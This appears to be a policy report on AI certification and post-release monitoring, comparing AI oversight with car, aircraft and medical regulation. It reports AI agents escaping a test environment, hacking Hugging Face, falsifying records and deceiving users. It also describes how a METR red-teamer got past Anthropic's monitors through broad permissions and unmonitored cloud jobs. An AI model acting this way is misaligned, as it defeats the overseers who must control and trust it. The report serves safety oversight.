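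The rule also sets no conditions for restarting a paused test. OpenAI took the shared service offline on July 5, and the break-in followed a restart two days later. The company plans to define who can approve a restart, but it hasn't said what evidence they will need. A short certificate could help here by recording that a second team had tried and failed to get out of the repaired environment, and that the agents no longer tried to escape when given an impossible task.

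Money and computing power also limit how much OpenAI can monitor. Its reasoning monitors had concentrated on coding agents used by its staff, not on research experiments like the July tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises significantly more computing power for this monitoring, which it aims to extend to all work in which a model has access to tools.

### Inspecting companies instead of models

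Someone has to inspect an AI company to find out whether it has left some of its agents unmonitored, because testing a model can't reveal this. METR tried such an inspection a few months before the break-in and published the results in May 2026 in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its full reasoning, and shared confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without people's knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence by means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would let them succeed).

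METR assessed AI agents' capabilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's moves.

Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

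METR found that the companies' monitors had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, but that the monitors varied in quality and a capable opponent could disable or fool them. Its best evidence came from Anthropic, where METR researcher David Rein spent several weeks playing the part of a rogue agent and got past the monitors with modest effort. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* lists the weaknesses Rein found, including overly broad permissions, cloud jobs that ran outside the monitoring, and monitors that were very easy to trick.

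Rein had one big advantage over an AI agent because Anthropic's monitors couldn't read a human's notes and planning. METR believes the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had seen these. An AI agent would have to plan such a complicated attack in its written reasoning, where a monitor could see it, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to carry one out. That conclusion will become less secure if models learn to do more of their planning without writing it down, as GPT-6 Astra already does to some extent.

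METR judged that agents in February and March 2026 could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it survive a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months. The July incident fits that judgement fairly well. The agents pursued a large project of their own for days without the right people noticing, but OpenAI could shut down most of the activity within days once it started looking. The incident doesn't exactly fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because staff had launched the agents themselves.

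METR says that the inspection wasn't designed to hold companies firmly to account. A company could leave without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its confidential information. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth left because of what METR had found.

Companies could also remove or anonymise their confidential information. METR mentioned these redactions only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it didn't contest all of them. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the main findings. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, although customers or regulators might find those the most useful part.

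These compromises gave METR access it couldn't have demanded. METR acknowledges that they also give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it inspects. But the companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. For the later investigation at OpenAI, the company chose the dates under review and could remove non-public information.

An inspection also goes out of date, much as a certificate does. METR's findings covered one month, and the Hugging Face break-in four months later involved a different model. METR designed the process to be repeated regularly and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. Repeated inspections would be more useful than a single one, though serious incidents could still happen between them.

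### What 44 incidents can and cannot show

To judge motive, METR also collected cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 so far. Eighteen come from METR's own tests of models that the companies shared, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that reported them anonymously. Twenty-five involve both overstepping and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection.

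The list shows that these failures happen, and most of the public cases seem to have occurred in real use. It doesn't show how often they happen, because nobody has counted the sessions in which agents behaved well. The failure rate would be a thousand times lower if the 44 cases came from a billion sessions than if they came from a million.

The number of incidents also depends partly on what METR and the companies choose to report. METR found more than 100 successful cases of cheating in its tests and listed only those that looked most interesting after a quick review. It excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's agents may misbehave more, or Anthropic may look harder or publish more. Ranking companies by this list would penalise those that disclose their failures.

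METR says that routine monitoring could catch all 44 cases if companies applied it, because no agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to end up on such a list. METR accepts that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. The agents that falsified their records in July had already gone further than those on the list, though mostly in harmless trials.

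The words "if applied" matter because a company could have an excellent monitor and still miss most incidents if the monitor covers only its coding agents. OpenAI attaches the same condition to its claim about the July incident.

To report a meaningful incident rate, a company would have to publish how many sessions it monitored, what share it left unmonitored, and how many confirmed incidents it found. It would also need to plant test cases to estimate how many incidents its monitors miss. If it found 44 incidents in a million monitored sessions and its monitors caught half of the planted cases, the true number in those sessions would be about 88, assuming the planted cases were about as hard to detect as real ones.

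### A fault that appeared only in use

The July agents did their harm before release, but some faults appear only after a model has passed its release tests and people are using it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. It later admitted that it had no specific release test for flattery. Some of its expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, but the company gave more weight to good test scores and the approval of users in trials. As with the messages that one team saw in May 2026, somebody inside the company had noticed a warning sign before the harm, but it was given too little weight. A certificate based on the same scores would also have missed the problem.

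Withdrawing the update worked reasonably well because the fault was easy to see and OpenAI ran the model on its own servers. It would have worked less well if users had liked the flattery enough not to complain, as partly happened in the trials. Withdrawal also couldn't undo any harm to people who had already acted on bad advice.

### Whether release is the right moment for the main check

Several researchers had warned before the July incident that a check at public release comes too late. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* contrasted AI with cars, toys and medical devices. Those products mainly endanger the people who use them, so it makes sense to test them before sale. But a powerful AI model can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody intended.

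*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) made a similar argument two years earlier. Under the product safety model, a company builds a system, tests it, and either releases it or sends it back for more work. Korzekwa objects that testers can't yet reliably predict how an advanced system will behave after release, and that the system could escape and cause harm during development. The second objection was largely speculative in 2023, but the Hugging Face break-in is now a clear example. Korzekwa also expected such systems to have a strong incentive to hide dangerous actions. The July agents tried to fool automated checks but made little effort to hide from people.

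In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, including Apollo Research co-founder Marius Hobbhahn, expect companies to use the most advanced systems internally first. They regard this internal deployment as a key source of both benefits and risks. A certificate for the email agent might protect the company that buys the agent, but it wouldn't protect anyone from the underlying model during the months when only its developer was using it.

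A more radical version holds that checks at release can increase the danger. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 blog post, points out that a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. If the first model has harmful goals, it could pass them on to a more capable successor. By the time anyone tests that successor for release, it might be able to hide its goals or escape. Meanwhile, outside researchers and the public can't study the model or prepare for it. The post's main example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on February 24, 2026 and still hadn't released publicly four months later.

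The post makes its argument tentatively and acknowledges that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. Releasing a model also helps rival companies speed up their own research, which may be the biggest drawback of releasing early. The argument is strongest if internal models do much of the work of building their successors and delay doesn't slow that work. A rule that held back both release and internal use would avoid the problem. The post recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use.

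If danger begins before release, that is a reason to test earlier, not to replace tests with monitoring. METR asks companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous ones before staff use it widely. It also asks for better internal monitoring and security, and says testing before release is likely necessary. Monitoring alone wouldn't deal with theft, for example, because a thief could run the model without the developer's monitors.

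The July incident is evidence for checking models earlier. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that one of the main model's training runs had made it increasingly likely to probe systems outside its task, and had in some cases rewarded this because it helped the model finish. A check during training could have detected this tendency before the model took a hacking test. OpenAI now plans to test alignment throughout development, including for models it never intends to release, and to set levels of misbehaviour at which it will intervene in training. Monitors that read the model's reasoning during training will provide some of the evidence, so the same monitor can support both a test and an intervention.

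But an earlier test is only as safe as the environment it runs in. Developers should test the isolation before putting a dangerous model inside it, and again whenever the environment changes. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to test isolation. A new model might still find a flaw that older ones missed, so it would be sensible to start with a few agents and short runs. The longer the July agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board, and together they achieved things that single agents probably couldn't have. A small first run would give agents less opportunity to work together like this, and would leave staff with far fewer transcripts to read if an alarm went off.

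## What happened to certified cars, aircraft and medical products

Regulators have certified cars, aircraft and medicines for decades and kept collecting evidence about them after sale. Their records show what certification missed, who noticed and how long it took, though they don't come from designed experiments. Volkswagen's diesels and Boeing's 737 MAX are famous because they went so badly, so they can't show how often certification fails. Studies of medicines and medical AI are better for that because they follow whole groups of approved products.

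### Cars that recognised the test

In the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new model. In the main emissions test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds while instruments analyse its exhaust. Volkswagen's diesels passed this test from the 2009 model year onwards. Their limit for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and help to form smog, was 0.07 grams per mile.

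The cars passed emissions tests because their software could detect a test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. A car that drives for several minutes without any steering is probably on rollers. The software ran the emission controls fully when the signs fitted a test and turned them down on the road, where the EPA found that the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

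The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected diesel cars sold in the US to be cleaner than those sold in Europe because the US limits were stricter. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three US diesels for the group, using portable equipment on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW X5 mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed when tested on rollers at a California state laboratory, so poor maintenance couldn't explain their high emissions on the road.

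The engineers published their road measurements, which revealed the problem, in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update, but California's regulator still measured too much pollution afterwards. By September 2015, about 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software. Volkswagen admitted the cheating that month because regulators wouldn't approve its 2016 models without an explanation.

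Deliberate cheating was only part of the problem. The European Commission's own researchers published road measurements in 2011 showing diesels well over their emissions limits, and the International Council on Clean Transportation found in 2014 that the newest European diesels it examined averaged about seven times the limit on the road. A carmaker can get this result without software that detects a test, by tuning the engine for a test that is short, gentle and entirely predictable.

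The Commission began work on a road test in 2011, and new models have had to pass one since September 2017. At first they could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and the EU has since cut this to about 1.1 times. Manufacturers and national authorities must also check cars already in use, up to five years old or 100,000 kilometres, and independent laboratories can do so too. Since September 2020, the Commission has been able to test cars itself, order recalls and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

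Roadside measurements have since shown much lower emissions from diesels that had to pass the road test than from earlier ones. The reduction came from better exhaust equipment, which the new test presumably gave carmakers a reason to fit. But the road test, too, covers only a limited range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, and a car can still pollute more outside that range.

### 135 days to ground the 737 MAX

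An aviation authority issues a type certificate once the manufacturer has shown that an aircraft design meets the safety rules. The manufacturer's duties continue for as long as the aircraft fly. In the United States, it must report certain failures to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 24 hours of confirming them, and airlines also report faults. The FAA can respond with an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying an aircraft. Aviation therefore combines certification with post-market monitoring, a legal duty to collect and act on evidence about a product after its sale or release.

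The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amended version of a design from the 1960s. The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, made the nose rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

Certification missed several weaknesses in MCAS:

- It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and a false reading could set it off again and again.
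- During development, Boeing had raised the most it could move the tail in one go from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and not everyone assessing its safety knew.
- Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a fault and start to correct it within about four seconds. Its tests of this didn't reproduce the many other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off, and the pilots' manual didn't explain the system.

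In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew work out which switches would stop it. They landed safely, but their report left out important details, and the aircraft flew again the next day, October 29, with the same fault. It crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

Within nine days of the first crash, the FAA issued a directive reminding pilots how to respond when the tail moves by itself. In December, its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed on March 13, 135 days after the first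 crash.

The FAA had a clear warning and full power to act, but it underestimated the danger. Its estimate of 15 crashes over a fleet life of about 45 years works out to one every three years. The second crash came 19 weeks after the first, when airlines had fewer than 400 of the aircraft. The FAA's decision resembles the one OpenAI's on-call staff made in June 2026, when they traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue. In both cases, the people in charge understood part of the problem and chose the least disruptive response that seemed to deal with it.

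The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors, acts only once for each event and can't overpower the pilots, who have to train in a simulator for a failure. A law passed that December requires manufacturers to tell the FAA more about systems like MCAS, and tightens supervision of the company employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf.

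### An automatic system that saves pilots

MCAS took control of an aircraft based on a bad measurement. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, also takes control automatically, and it has a very good record. It rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot described by Hobbs and colleagues. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from hard turns. The Air Force has attributed about a quarter of its F-16 losses and three-quarters of its F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

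Auto GCAS continuously calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began a standard recovery now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard, and then returns control to the pilot. Pilots can override it. Its designers wanted it to act later than any alert pilot would, so that it would almost never interfere with deliberate low flying.

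The Air Force began to install the system in its F-16s in 2014. By the time its developers won the 2018 Collier Trophy, an American aviation award, the system had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft. Later counts reach about a dozen aircraft. These counts are good evidence because flight recordings show where each aircraft was heading, and the system acts only when a crash is seconds away. But they leave out unnecessary activations and crashes the system failed to prevent.

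Auto GCAS's task, avoiding collisions with the ground, is unusually well suited to a guarantee. The aircraft can measure its own position and speed, the harm is hitting a mapped surface, and one recovery manoeuvre works nearly everywhere. The Simplex design needs the same three conditions, and a general-purpose AI agent doing office work has none of them. Even Auto GCAS can't avoid a new tower that is missing from its map or rescue an aircraft that is too slow to climb.

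The Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system needed a great deal of testing before anyone relied on it. Engineers flew early versions in the 1980s, about 30 years before the Air Force adopted it. MCAS, which was not certified properly, shows that a runtime safeguard that can take over from a pilot needs its own certification.

### A third of new medicines

Medicines give a better idea of how often approval misses something. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that 32% of them later had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new "boxed" warning (the most serious kind on a US label) or an FDA safety communication. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

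Approval trials are too small and short to find every harm. Most of the main trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge. If none of 1,000 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three. If a million people then take the drug, 3,000 could have that side effect. A six-month trial of any size will also miss a harm that takes two years to develop.

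Of the 123 events behind the 32% figure, 61 were boxed warnings, 59 were safety communications and three were withdrawals, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. In most cases, doctors could keep using the drug more carefully, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of approvals were mistakes. Events were more common among psychiatric drugs, biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms), drugs given accelerated approval (a faster route) and drugs the FDA approved close to its deadline. The deadline pattern could mean that rushed reviewers miss more, or that difficult drugs take longer to review.

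*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) approved through the faster route between 2011 and 2020 later had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This rate appears much higher than the one Downing and colleagues found, but it includes 33 drugs with ordinary new label warnings, which they didn't count. At most 12 of the 52 (23%) had one of the three more serious kinds of event. A certifier could make its record look much better or worse by changing what it counts.

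Some harms from medical products are hard to detect because they resemble common illnesses. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and about 20 million Americans took it. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect the drug. Merck, its maker, withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after a trial for a different use found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as with a placebo. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to require further studies and label changes after approval. It also told the agency to build a system for searching large collections of health records, so the agency would rely less on doctors' reports.

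### Medical AI at new hospitals

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had reached 1,614 by September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Most of the devices help to interpret scans or heart readings, and none uses generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

AI medical devices get less testing than a new drug. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that most only have to be "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Only three had evidence on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Many of the others may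 work well, but clearance does little to show whether they benefit patients.

A device that worked in one hospital may do worse in the next, because the patients, equipment and record-keeping differ. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* combined 82 comparisons of how intensive-care models performed at their original hospitals and at new ones. The models' AUC, a measure of how well they rank patients by risk, fell by 0.037 on average, but the change varied widely. About half lost more than 0.05 and the worst lost 0.391, while about one in 18 gained more than 0.05.

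*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found lower performance on outside data in all six studies it reviewed, though some drops were small. Among elderly trauma patients, one model detected about the same share of real cases as in its original test, but the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%, so its false alarm rate rose from 6% to 30%. A hospital that checked only the share of real cases detected would have missed this decline.

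The best-known example is a sepsis model from Epic, which makes hospital record software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The FDA hadn't cleared it as a medical device, so hospitals had to rely mainly on Epic's own figures.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covered 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. The model missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases, though it raised alarms in 18% of stays. At other hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction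 Model of Sepsis*.

Epic brought out a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems. It beat the first version at every one, and its AUC was in line with Epic's figures or better. The table shows each site's results when the alarm threshold is set to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

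| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed (0 to 100) | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

No single threshold would suit all four hospitals. Michigan would miss many more cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory's staff would get many more false alarms with Michigan's. A certificate that listed one threshold and one detection rate would be wrong almost everywhere, so each hospital needs its own test. The results also make the model look somewhat better than it is, because they leave out the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available.

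The first version stayed in use after its fault was found. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used it, while 95 used its replacement. Some may have tested the original locally and found that it worked well enough, but nobody had the job of deciding whether to switch it off.

### What recalls reveal

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%) by August 2024, after a median of 458 days. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 60 recalled devices out of 950 a few months later. Those 60 devices had 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of clearance, which is about twice the share for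 all devices cleared by the same route.

Many of the AI devices had been on sale for only a year or two when the researchers counted, so their slower faults hadn't had time to appear. The medians for AI devices and drugs therefore aren't comparable, and they don't show that AI faults appear sooner than the side effects of drugs.

Better testing before clearance may prevent some recalls. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but much of this gap could have other causes. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that a typical device with no reported problems had a 4.9% chance of being recalled within a year without a study and a 3.7% chance with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Lee and colleagues found a stronger link. In their study, devices without clinical validation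 had nearly three times the odds of a recall. Companies that pay for clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways, so neither result proves that the studies prevented recalls.

A recall also does not always mean that the AI went wrong. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. The most common problems reported among recalled devices concerned how people used them, and testing the model alone would not reveal such problems.

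The absence of a recall is weak evidence of safety, because somebody has to notice a fault first. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of reported problems and also safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Clinicians are likely to report a device that freezes, but a device that slowly gets worse at spotting tumours may look normal in every individual case.

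### Moves towards monitoring in 2026

The Congressional Research Service points out that the FDA's rules assume a device stays largely the same after the agency has judged it. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a plan for future changes along with the device and make those changes without a new application. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that most makers of AI devices don't use such plans.

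The FDA is now paying for better evidence from hospitals. ECRI (2026), a patient safety nonprofit, announced on December 3 that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes a group of hospitals that will supply more than 12 months of data for public dashboards and independent reports. Recruitment runs until March 2027, so the first results will take some time. The contract is closer to oversight than to runtime control because it sets up a way to measure problems but not to switch devices off.

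Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals to decide before they buy a device how they will detect a failure and who has the authority to take the device offline. This advice could have helped the hospitals that kept the first Epic model. Schabacker also doubted that having a doctor glance at each AI reading of an X-ray offers much protection, unless the hospital checks how many errors the doctor catches.

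Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that Britain and the EU, like the US, spent the year shifting oversight of medical AI from the approval process to real-world use, through conditional authorisation and monitoring requirements. For example, draft guidance for Britain's health service would limit five AI tools for prostate scans to a two-year trial, according to a summary on Yesil's site. Harvey adds that patients will benefit only if somebody enforces the monitoring and pays for it.

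Two trade groups for device makers object to special rules for AI, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. AdvaMed wants the FDA to rely on existing quality systems and regulations instead of building a new framework. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association agrees and adds that existing rules already make companies monitor feedback and handle complaints. That approach is reasonable for faults that users notice, but it doesn't help much with a gradual loss of accuracy, which produces few complaints and shows up only when someone compares many predictions with patients' outcomes.

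### How far the comparison carries

Cars, aircraft and drugs change slowly, so slow monitoring has time to work. A language model might not stay on the market long enough. Volkswagen's cheating lasted about seven years, and among the drugs in Downing's study that had a safety event, the median time to the first one was 4.2 years. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 two months after Fable 5.1. A study that needed 12 months of data on each version would describe models that most customers had stopped using.

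These products also have defined tasks. Engineers agree on how to measure grams per mile or height above the ground, and doctors have criteria for sepsis, though these are harder to apply. A payments agent with a daily cap is fairly similar, and a monitor for it could come close to the reliability of Auto GCAS. The email agent is much less similar, because people can disagree about whether an email did harm.

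Harms are also easier to count in aviation than in AI. Airliner crashes are obvious, so two were enough to ground the 737 MAX worldwide. A payroll file leaked by an AI system could go unnoticed for years, so Vioxx is probably a better guide to such harms than the MAX.

Most of these products don't respond to being tested. A drug has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy. Volkswagen's cars are the exception, which makes them the closest parallel to a model with evaluation awareness, but the AI problem is harder. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote code to detect tests, and outside researchers later found it in the cars' software. A model can learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it, and nobody can simply read that ability in the weights. The cars' software also didn't recognise the road measurements as a test, while a capable model may recognise even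 a realistic test.

A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers has an advantage over all of these manufacturers, because it can record everything the model does and replace every copy within hours. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it. Volkswagen's cars weren't sending exhaust readings to a regulator, and 59% of the AI device recalls that Lee and colleagues counted were still unresolved when their study ended. A developer loses this advantage once it publishes the model's weights.

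## Laws and proposals that tie a certificate to continued monitoring

A car or a drug can lose its approval after it goes on sale, and AI law is slowly moving in the same direction. The EU has adopted duties that apply before and after a product's release but has postponed most of them, while American states mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### What the EU asks for before release

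The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are either safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or systems for listed uses such as education, policing and hiring. The email agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but it would if the company used it to rank job applicants. The company would then usually become the legal "provider", with the duties that brings. The original vendor would have to supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. That duty comes from a July 2026 amending law, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

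The same amendment delayed the high-risk rules. They will apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027 and to regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The amendment delayed them partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October, the standards bodies had published only one, on how a provider manages quality.

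Before release, a provider must carry out a "conformity assessment" to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most listed uses, providers do this themselves, so a vendor could sell the applicant-ranking agent based on its own assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an official guide to that part of the Act, explains that biometric systems can require an outside assessor, called a notified body. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to more of the listed uses. Regulated products follow the procedures in their own laws.

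The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates from notified bodies to four years for listed uses and five for regulated products, and requires a new assessment before any extension. A notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. Few listed systems will have one of these certificates, though, and four years is a long time for a product whose underlying model may change every few months.

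### Stop buttons, modifications and monitoring plans

The Act's closest equivalent to runtime control is its rule on human oversight, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*. Providers must design a high-risk system so that its overseers can notice anomalies, override its output, and use a stop button or something similar to halt it "in a safe state". For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities.

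Article 14's "safe state" requirement is good because an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files can leave them in disarray. But the article sets no detection rate or response time, and its remedy for automation bias is that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Awareness alone probably won't keep someone attentive through hundreds of routine approvals. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

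A provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 of the EU AI Act gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider described in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

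Replacing the model inside the applicant-ranking agent would presumably count as a substantial modification if nobody had planned for it. A long series of small edits to the agent's instructions is harder to classify, even if together they change its behaviour just as much. The Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026, when the think tank CERRE published *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. Until the guidelines appear, vendors have a reason to describe their future changes as broadly as they can.

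Article 72, on post-market monitoring, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still complies. Where relevant, they must also study how it interacts with other AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 72* gives September 2, 2027 as the deadline for official guidance and a template for monitoring plans, only three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

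The Act mostly lets the provider decide what to measure and how often. The data "may" come from the organisations using the system but does not have to, so the provider could miss failures that happen there. A good template could fix much of this by including fields for a failure rate, a detection rate and the number of uses behind each figure.

The rules also leave a gap for older products. Under the amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, most systems already on the market when the rules start are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. A vendor therefore has an incentive to release its product before the rules start and then avoid major redesigns, even ones that would make it safer.

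Separate rules have applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues note in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) that developers of the models with the greatest systemic risk already have duties to monitor them and report serious incidents. The July amendment also strengthened enforcement for products. Where one company makes both the model and the product built on it, the AI Office is now the sole supervisor in most cases. It can inspect the company and order a product off the market.

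### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

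These laws rely mainly on publicity, reporting and fines. A developer doesn't need anyone's approval before it releases a model, so there is no certificate to revoke. The Illinois audits come closest to a certificate, but a developer that releases a new model every two months would release about six between audits.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, but it might still have qualified under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. That part excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, and the behaviour must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether a few hundred agents cheating on a hacking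 test meet those conditions.

One provision of SB 53 applies to models before release. It requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries can't stop an agent while it is misbehaving, but they give someone outside the company information about internal deployment.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

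In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and users didn't get them back until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

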